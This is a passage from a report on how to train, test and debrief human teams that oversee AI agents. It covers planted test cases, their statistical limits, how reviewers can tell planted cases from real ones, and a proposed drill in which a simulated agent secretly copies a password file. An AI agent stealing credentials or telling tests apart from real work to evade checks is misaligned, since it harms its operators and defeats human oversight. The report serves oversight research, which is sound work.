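Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, examined team training and debriefs. *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (Salas, DiazGranados and colleagues, 2008) covered 2,650 teams. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples of people who did or didn't debrief. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies of the after-action review, another name for a debrief.

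The two reviews of debriefs report their results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Salas and colleagues report correlations, which can be converted to *d* if the trained and untrained groups are the same size. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* shows where an average team with training or debriefs would rank among teams without them.

| Review | What improved | Average effect | Share of the comparison group that an average team would beat |
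|---|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues | Teamwork processes | Correlation 0.44 (*d* about 0.98) | 84% |
| Salas and colleagues | Performance | Correlation 0.39 (*d* about 0.85) | 80% |
| Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Effectiveness after debriefs | *d* = 0.67 | 75% |
| Keiser and Arthur | Several measures after debriefs | *d* = 0.79 | 79% |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as an improvement of about 25%. This appears to mean that an average team would move from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. It doesn't mean the team would make 25% fewer mistakes.

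The number of extra problems an oversight team would catch after training depends on how much teams differ beforehand. If teams catch 70% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, training with an effect of *d* = 0.67 would raise the average to about 73%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would raise the average to about 80%. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which standard deviation is closer for AI oversight teams.

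Training improved process and performance by similar amounts in the review by Salas and colleagues, but a company should still measure them separately. Responders who read the same faulty summary aloud, listen and repeat it back correctly would score well on communication but miss the problem.

### Planted test cases

People can learn from a debrief only if someone knows what happened, and oversight teams seldom find out about the problems they missed. Planted test cases have known answers, so a debrief on them can show the team what it missed.

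Airports train and test screeners with a method called threat image projection. During normal screening, software adds a picture of a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message saying whether they caught or missed the test image. This gives screeners practice with threats that almost never appear in real bags, and it lets the airport score how well they detect them.

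Planting threats also makes threats more common, and in the image-search experiment described earlier, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. Planting might therefore also improve detection of real threats, though perhaps only if screeners can't tell planted threats from real ones. Scores on planted threats measure only how well people recognise a threat on the screen, because the exercise ends before anyone searches a bag or calls the police.

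Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose something similar for people who oversee AI agents. An organisation would plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, retrained or moved to other work. They argue that these checks would keep working even when the overseer's own judgement has deteriorated, but they haven't tested them.

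One miss is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the reviewer. Suppose a rested reviewer catches 80% of planted cases, a tired one catches 50%, and reviewers are tired 20% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the reviewer is tired rises from 20% to about 38%. That may justify offering a ten-minute break, but it would be unfair to treat the miss as proof that the reviewer needs retraining.

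Small tests also give imprecise scores. If a team catches 16 of 20 planted cases, its measured rate is 80%. The usual 95% interval includes every true rate that would make a result this far from it reasonably likely:

- At a true rate of 56%, the team would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more.
- At a true rate of 94%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or fewer.

The interval runs from 56% to 94%, so the team may miss anywhere from 6% to 44% of such cases. If the team had caught 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

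Comparisons over time are just as uncertain. If a team's true rate stayed at 70%, there would still be more than a 20% chance that its scores on two 20-case tests differed by four or more. A manager who saw the score rise from 12 to 16 after a training course could easily mistake luck for an effect of the course. Individual scores take even longer to collect. If five reviewers share one planted case a day, each will need 100 days to see 20.

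A larger test will still overestimate a team's performance if its cases are easier than real ones. Suppose a team catches all 10 blatant cases in a 20-case test but only 6 of the 10 subtle ones, for a score of 80%. If four in five real problems are subtle, the team would catch only about 68% of real problems. The company should report results for blatant and subtle cases separately and choose a mix that resembles its real incidents as far as it knows them.

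Reviewers may also recognise that a case is artificial. Suppose they catch 70% of realistic cases. If half of the planted cases have a giveaway, such as an odd project name, and reviewers catch all of those, they will score 85%. Careful reviewers may be the most likely to spot a planted case, because they check the network log and find no entries that match the transcript. The company could test for this by asking other reviewers to guess which cases in a mixed set are planted. If they do much better than chance, the planted cases need to be more realistic.

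Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for performance reviews. Once a score affects people's pay, they have a reason to learn to recognise planted cases or to escalate anything odd. Recording false alarms as well as misses would reveal the excessive escalation. Some individual feedback is still useful, because people in the chemical-plant experiments stopped loafing when they expected it.

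### A sample drill for an oversight team

The following drill is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it. It takes an hour and uses copied logs and a simulated agent, so a pause can't interrupt real work. The responders know it is an exercise but don't know what is wrong.

| Minute | What happens | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alert reports that one agent has connected to an unfamiliar server. This is a false alarm, because the server hosts an approved software package. | When somebody opens the alert, and what evidence they use to close it |
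| 10 | A summary describes a second agent's work as routine. It was written from logs that end 40 minutes earlier, and the agent has since copied a file of passwords. | Who notices the gap, when, and whom they tell |
| 30 | A new shift takes over both cases. | Whether the handover states which records nobody has checked, and whether the new shift repeats this correctly |
| 45 | The owner of a file server phones about an unusual login. | Whether anyone connects the call with the second agent |
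| 60 | The exercise ends. | When somebody decided to pause the agent, and when it stopped |

The observers should score the process and the outcome separately, because a team that notices the missing logs but can't get them in time has a different problem from one that never looks. The exercise includes a false alarm because otherwise a team could stop the dangerous agent by pausing every agent, without judging which one was dangerous.

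The drill needs several versions, including one in which the first alert is real and the gap in the logs is harmless. Otherwise responders will learn that the trouble is always in the missing logs, just as the spacecraft students learned about one kind of failure and stayed vulnerable to another. The debrief can follow the guided method, using the times the observers recorded to settle disagreements about who knew what.

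To find out whether the drill works, a company could give it to a randomly chosen half of its shifts and then test every shift on a new case. Three months later, before the other half trains, it could test them all again on another new case. Most companies have few shifts, so they would need to run several rounds or combine results with other companies.

### Decay over time

In the 2012 spacecraft experiment, the effect of seeing the aid fail once lasted the whole session, about two hours. The students' trust in the aid recovered over roughly 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check it. On average, they looked at 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for students who hadn't seen a failure. Asking reviewers how much they trust a monitor may be a poor way to tell whether they still check it.

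Two hours is a short time in a job that people do for years. The effect may also fade sooner in other tasks. In the coding experiment described earlier, the extra care people took after an obvious defect seemed to wear off within a single task. The spacecraft students had learned a fixed set of readings to check for each diagnosis, while the programmers had to work out a new test for each task. A specific habit may last longer than a general sense of caution. If so, training should teach particular checks, such as comparing the last time in the log with the time on the summary.

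Research on other skills suggests that people will need refresher training. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined studies of people who had stopped practising a skill. Their skills declined more the longer they went without practice, and the decline was larger for mental tasks than for physical ones. How often an oversight team should retrain is unknown, and the best guide would be its own results on planted cases.

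People can also lose skills while working if a machine does the part that needs practice. In another of their experiments, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students control the spacecraft by hand in the first and last parts of the test. In between, most of them worked with an aid, while a comparison group continued by hand. Unlike the others, students whose aid had carried out the repairs itself did not get better at stabilising the system by hand, but their ability to diagnose faults didn't suffer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI help. A reviewer who normally reads machine-written summaries could, for example, read a few complete transcripts each month and write the summaries themselves.

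### Transfer to unfamiliar events

The spacecraft experiments suggest that training carries over poorly from one kind of automation failure to another. The Navy's coordination training helped teams in new scenarios, but these resembled the ones they had practised. Neither result shows how a trained team would respond to an agent that behaves in a way nobody has imagined.

Changing who works together may help teams adapt. *Team coordination dynamics* describes an experiment in which teams with changed membership adapted better to new obstacles than teams that had stayed together. Only methods more complex than conventional analysis revealed the differences in how the teams coordinated, so the finding needs more support. People who seldom work together also know less about who has which expertise. A company could therefore mix its shifts for some drills and keep the usual teams for real alerts.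 Staff would practise with unfamiliar colleagues, but those responding to an escaped agent would still know each other's expertise.
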